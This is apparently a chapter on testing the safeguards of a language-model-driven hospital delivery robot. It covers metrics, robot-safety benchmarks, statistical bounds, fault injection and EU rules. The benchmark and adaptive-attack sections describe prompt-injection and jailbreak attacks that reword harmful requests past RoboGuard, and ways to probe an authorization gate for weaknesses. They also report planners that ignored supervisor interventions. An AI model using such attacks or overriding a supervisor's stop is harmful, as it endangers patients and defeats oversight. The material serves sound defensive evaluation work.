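Before the robot drives among patients, someone has to show that its safeguards work. A useful test is to make the planner's output wrong on purpose, break components, and record what reaches the motors. Ten correct deliveries of P1 would be weak evidence, because a robot without a gate would probably manage them too.

### Five measurements

| Measure | What to count | Out of |
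|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions executed | Actions outside the signed mission that reach the controller | Unauthorized actions the planner proposed |
| Unsafe actions executed | Actions that break a physical limit | Unsafe actions the planner proposed |
| Useful work completed | Missions finished as ordered | Legitimate missions attempted |
| False refusals | Legitimate actions the gate refused | Legitimate actions proposed |
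| Worst-case delay | The longest time from proposal to decision | All decisions, including those under heavy load, faults and attacks |

Chepuri and Srivastava recommend judging safety, authorization and task completion separately. Otherwise, a system can look secure because it stops the robot, or useful when it completes the wrong mission. They also propose pairing each signed mission with a safe but unauthorized alternative, such as Station 103 instead of Station 101, so that success or failure depends on a single field.

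The right-hand column is easy to get wrong. In 131 of the 240 AuthGuard-R trials, the planner ignored the injected text and the gate had nothing unauthorized to block, so only the other 109 tested the gate. A tester who reported 240 blocked attacks would credit the gate with the planner's own resistance, which the hospital might lose when it changes models. Testers can avoid this error by running identical plans with and without the gate, as Liu and colleagues did in their enforcement experiment.

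### Scores that reward doing nothing

A robot can avoid unauthorized actions simply by failing to act. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine planning systems on 450 hazardous and 300 safe tasks in simulated homes. With GPT-4 as its model, a system called CoELA achieved the hazardous goal in 16 percent of the tasks with detailed instructions, the lowest rate of the nine. But it refused none of those tasks and left 96 percent of the longer tasks unfinished, so its low risk rate came at least partly from its poor ability to complete tasks.

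*RoboJailBench* combines two rates to prevent this. If *S* is the share of harmful goals the model rejects and *U* is the share of harmless goals it accepts, the score is their harmonic mean:

2*SU*/(*S* + *U*)

A robot that never moves has *S* = 1 and *U* = 0, so it scores zero, as does a robot that obeys everyone. But the formula treats the two rates as interchangeable. A robot that obeys every harmless request and one harmful request in five scores 0.89. A robot that rejects every harmful request and one harmless request in five gets the same score, though a hospital would much prefer the second robot.

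*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a draft framework for evaluating language models that advise chemical plant operators. A proposed action must pass five sets of checks, which cover the integrity of the record, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the authority to act and the predicted physical consequences. An action that fails any of them gets no overall score, however useful it would have been. Holding, verifying and calling for help count as valid actions, so a model does not lose points for caution when the evidence is poor. A hospital could apply the same rule by setting fixed limits on unauthorized and unsafe actions, then comparing completed deliveries only among robots that meet those limits.

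Task completion rates can also mislead. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) included 25 scenarios in which a supervisor intervened during the task, for example to stop it. A planner with a governance layer obeyed every time and completed 52 percent of the tasks, while two planners that never detected the interventions completed all of them. Some of the tasks the governed planner left unfinished were therefore correct behavior, so a test should define success by the latest valid order.

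### What the benchmarks have found

In *SafeAgentBench*, even the most cautious system refused only 10 percent of the detailed hazardous tasks. Switching between GPT-4 and three open models changed the average refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points. The models are old now, but the study still shows how much a risk rate can depend on the scoring method. Yin and colleagues judged each task in two ways, by checking the final state of the simulator and by having GPT-4 read the plan. For one system, the first method gave a risk rate of 36 percent and the second gave 17 percent. For another, the rates were 54 and 69 percent. Neither method is clearly right, because the simulator has no "wet" state to register spilled water, and a language model may misjudge a plan.

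The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores perception, planning and execution separately. Many systems perceived a hazard but did not produce a safe plan, and a single pass-or-fail score would not have shown which step failed.

*RoboJailBench* also tests Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 against four attacks. It pairs each of 590 images with one harmful and one harmless instruction. The most effective attack rewords a harmful request to disguise it. On four of the six image sets, it succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of cases, whether the model had no defense, a defensive prompt or RoboGuard. RoboGuard helped more against RoboPAIR, another of the attacks, reducing its success rate on the benchmark's own images from 81 to 31 percent. The researchers found that when RoboGuard translated a request into robot functions, it sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or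 "violently" that signaled danger.

*EmbodiedGovBench* comes closest to testing a gate. Its 125 simulated scenarios cover restricted skills, changing conditions, faults, software upgrades and human intervention. In the 25 scenarios with restricted skills, the governed planner made no unauthorized calls, while two of the three others had an average unauthorized rate of 34 percent. Over all 125 scenarios, the governed planner completed 69.6 percent of tasks, compared with 88 to 89.6 percent for the others. It detected every upgrade made during a task but scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plan safely, which is a concern for hospitals that expect to update their robots often. All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery from faults, so those scenarios were probably too easy.

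| Benchmark | What it evaluates | What a hospital would still need to test |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeAgentBench* | Plans carried out in simulated homes | Attacks, and newer models |
| *RoboJailBench* | An answer of "okay" or "deny" to an instruction and one still image | Whether a harmful command reaches the motors |
| *EmbodiedGovBench* | Simulated household tasks under rules written by the benchmark's developers | Independent rules, and real versions of the planners it imitates |
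| *ADMITBench* | Proposed actions for a reactor and a distillation column | Everything specific to robots |

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score on their benchmark predicts fewer incidents in real use.

### What zero failures in 109 trials means

AuthGuard-R's gate rejected all 109 unauthorized proposals, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the gate fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

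*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For *n* = 109, this gives about 2.7 percent. If the planner made one unauthorized proposal a day, a failure rate that high would let through about ten a year. Using all 240 attempts would give 1.2 percent, but that would include trials that never tested the gate. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 bad proposals without a failure.

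The same formula applies to other kinds of good results. AuthGuard-R accepted all seven legitimate actions in its test, which is compatible with a false refusal rate of up to 35 percent. *RoboJailBench* reports 0 successes in 100 attacks as "0.00±0.00", although the upper bound on the success rate is 3 percent. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero whenever every trial has the same outcome.

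The 109 proposals are probably not independent trials, because they came from five kinds of mission change and a deterministic gate tends to treat every example of one kind alike. If each kind counts as a single trial, *n* is 5 and the bound rises to 45 percent. Even that figure assumes the five kinds are a random sample of all possible kinds, but the researchers chose them.

An attacker also does not choose proposals at random. If one proposal in a million gets past the gate because of an error in how the gate compares room names, a test with 109 proposals would almost certainly miss the error. An attacker who finds the error can use it every time, with a success rate close to 100 percent. The bound applies to proposals like those in the test and does not limit what a determined attacker could find.

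### Searching for the exception

A fixed attack uses a prepared list of inputs, while an adaptive attack changes its inputs in response to the system. A convincing adaptive attack targets the defense as well as the planner. The adaptive attacks on AuthGuard-R changed only in response to the planner's replies and did not test the gate for weaknesses, such as two room names that the normalizer treats as one.

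A tester can look for those weaknesses without a language model by assuming that the attacker already controls the planner and sending proposals straight to the gate. A program can generate missions and actions with unusual names, extreme numbers and times just before and after expiry, then compare the gate's decision on each with that of a second checker written by someone else. If each decision takes 5 milliseconds, a million take less than an hour and a half.

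A report on an attack should state what the attacker knew and could access. Huang and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the whole system, gray-box attackers, who know part of it, and black-box attackers, who can only interact with it from outside. A design that survives only black-box attacks may depend on its details staying secret. Testers can check the design better if they have the source code, as they did for DARPA's helicopter.

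Fault injection covers failures that can happen without an attacker. The tester stops the gate during a drive, disconnects the scanner, sets a clock back, fills the disk that holds the log and restores an old copy of the mission registry. Each fault needs a pass condition written in advance, such as "the robot brakes within 0.2 seconds and refuses new missions". Some faults should occur together, because a network failure may prevent the robot from reporting a sensor failure. About 30 percent of the recovery scenarios in *EmbodiedGovBench* included a second fault.

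Simulation works well for testing the gate's logic, which depends on names, times and permissions, but it gives much weaker evidence about braking, sensors and wireless links. Jäger and colleagues' monitor, for example, passed every simulated run at a setting that failed on the physical robot. The hospital therefore needs to run trials with a fully loaded robot on its own floors and ramps, first with dummies and then with people.

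Worst-case delay is hard to establish by measurement alone. The two-board camera system described earlier never took more than 58 milliseconds in 10,000 cycles. Even if the cycles were independent, a slower one could still occur up to three times in 10,000, or about once every three minutes at 20 cycles a second. A designer can calculate a worst case for simple software on dedicated hardware, but any other system needs a watchdog.

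### What the Machinery Regulation requires

In the European Union, the robot must meet legal requirements as well as pass the hospital's own tests before it can go into service. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and repeals the Machinery Directive on the same day, as the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. Some guides still give 14 January, the original date, which was later officially corrected, as IBF Solutions explains.

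The regulation covers the delivery robot even if the maker sells it without the software for its particular job. The regulation excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, as well as machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. A hospital that builds a robot for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

Annex III contains the mandatory safety requirements, two of which apply directly to the path from the planner to the motors. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device, including a remote one, does not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must also record changes to that software.

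Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. A fault or a lost wireless connection must not create a hazardous situation either. A control system with "self-evolving" behavior and some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.

A design with a separate gate and safety controller suits these rules, because the manufacturer can identify and protect a small amount of safety software. The rules fit the planner less well. The false notice in the corridor doesn't corrupt any software or connection, so section 1.1.9 barely applies. Section 1.2.1 covers malicious attempts, but only where they lead to hazardous situations, and a safe drive to the wrong nurse is probably not one. The "defined task" requirement comes closest to authorization. A signed mission gives the robot a defined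 task, but an instruction such as "tidy the ward kitchen" hardly does.

It is also unclear which planners count as "self-evolving", because Article 3 does not define the term. A model that keeps learning on the ward would presumably qualify, but lawyers could argue about one whose weights never change. This matters because Annex I requires an outside assessor for self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A manufacturer who relies on the planner's refusals to protect people may be giving it a safety function, and the case is simpler if conventional software provides that protection instead.

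In the European Union, an update to a robot requires a new conformity assessment if it is a substantial modification, according to a summary by iTeh Standards. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs certain new protective measures. Replacing the language model behind an unchanged gate would probably not qualify, particularly if the manufacturer had planned for it. Adding a skill that moves the arm near patients might qualify if it requires a new protective device and changes to the safety controller.

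### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Until this summer, the robot's maker also had to prepare for the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then moved machinery to a different part of the Act's annex. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says this removes the technical duties for high-risk AI. The regulation has been in force since 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* explains that delegated acts are to add AI-specific safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation later. Manufacturers are therefore designing planners for rules whose details may still change.

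The amending regulation also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. AI meant solely for automation, convenience or user assistance does not count as having a safety function. Most planners would fall into this category, even though their mistakes can move a robot. Excluding them is reasonable if other components prevent the harm, but it leaves a gap if nobody has built those components.

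The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. The main duties, which apply from 11 December 2027, include secure default settings, protection against unauthorized access, integrity of commands and data, security updates and a list of software components. A robot that ships with SROS2 turned off and the same key in every unit would probably not meet these duties.

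The act also requires that products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Researchers know that injected text can mislead planners, and no update removes this weakness completely. The manufacturer's best argument is that the gate prevents an attacker from exploiting it to cause an unauthorized action. The act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designs or takes responsibility for, if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A general-purpose cloud model from another company may fall outside that definition, even though the robot cannot plan without it.

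### Standards for robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which has one part for the industrial robot and another for the complete installation, added cybersecurity requirements for attacks that could affect safety. For an industrial arm, that means assessing threats to functions such as speed limits and protective stops, and preventing unauthorized changes to them. The standard barely covers the case of a planner that chooses the wrong object while acting within its permissions.

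The delivery robot is not an industrial robot in that sense, so ISO 13482, which covers service robots, is a closer match. ISO is also developing ISO 25785-1 for machines that must balance actively, including humanoids. It covers physical hazards such as falling, but not how a language model interprets a request. A manufacturer can combine these standards with the network zones in IEC 62443, but still has to argue separately that the planner cannot exceed its authority.

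### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It suits a robot with many safeguards because each test covers only part of the path. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. The Machinery Regulation does not require one by name, but much of the same evidence belongs in the technical documentation it does require, which EU-OSHA lists as Annex IV.

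For the delivery robot, the main claim could be that no planner output can by itself make the robot leave its signed mission or break a physical limit in this hospital. Several narrower claims have to support this main claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the gate | Network permissions, and attempts to send commands from every other program | A maintenance tool with its own access |
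| The gate refuses actions outside the mission | Generated proposals, adaptive attacks and a review of the code | A mission that permits too much |
| The robot stops in time | Braking tests with a full load on the hospital's floors | Worn brakes or newly polished floors |
| A fault leads to a minimal-risk state | Fault injection on the physical robot | A combination of faults that nobody tested |
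| Staff notice wrong missions before signing | Trials on the ward that include deliberately wrong requests | Too many approvals in a shift |

The last column is as important as the evidence, because a developer who collects only supporting results can produce a long document that proves little. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft and its crew of 14, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. Someone outside the project should therefore try to defeat each claim, and the hospital should reopen the case after any incident that contradicts an assumption.

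The case also shows what to retest after a change. If the hospital installs a new planner, the evidence for the first four claims should still hold, as long as none of it relied on the old planner behaving well. The hospital needs to measure completed deliveries and false refusals again. It also needs new measurements for the claim about staff, because the new planner may send nurses more approval requests.
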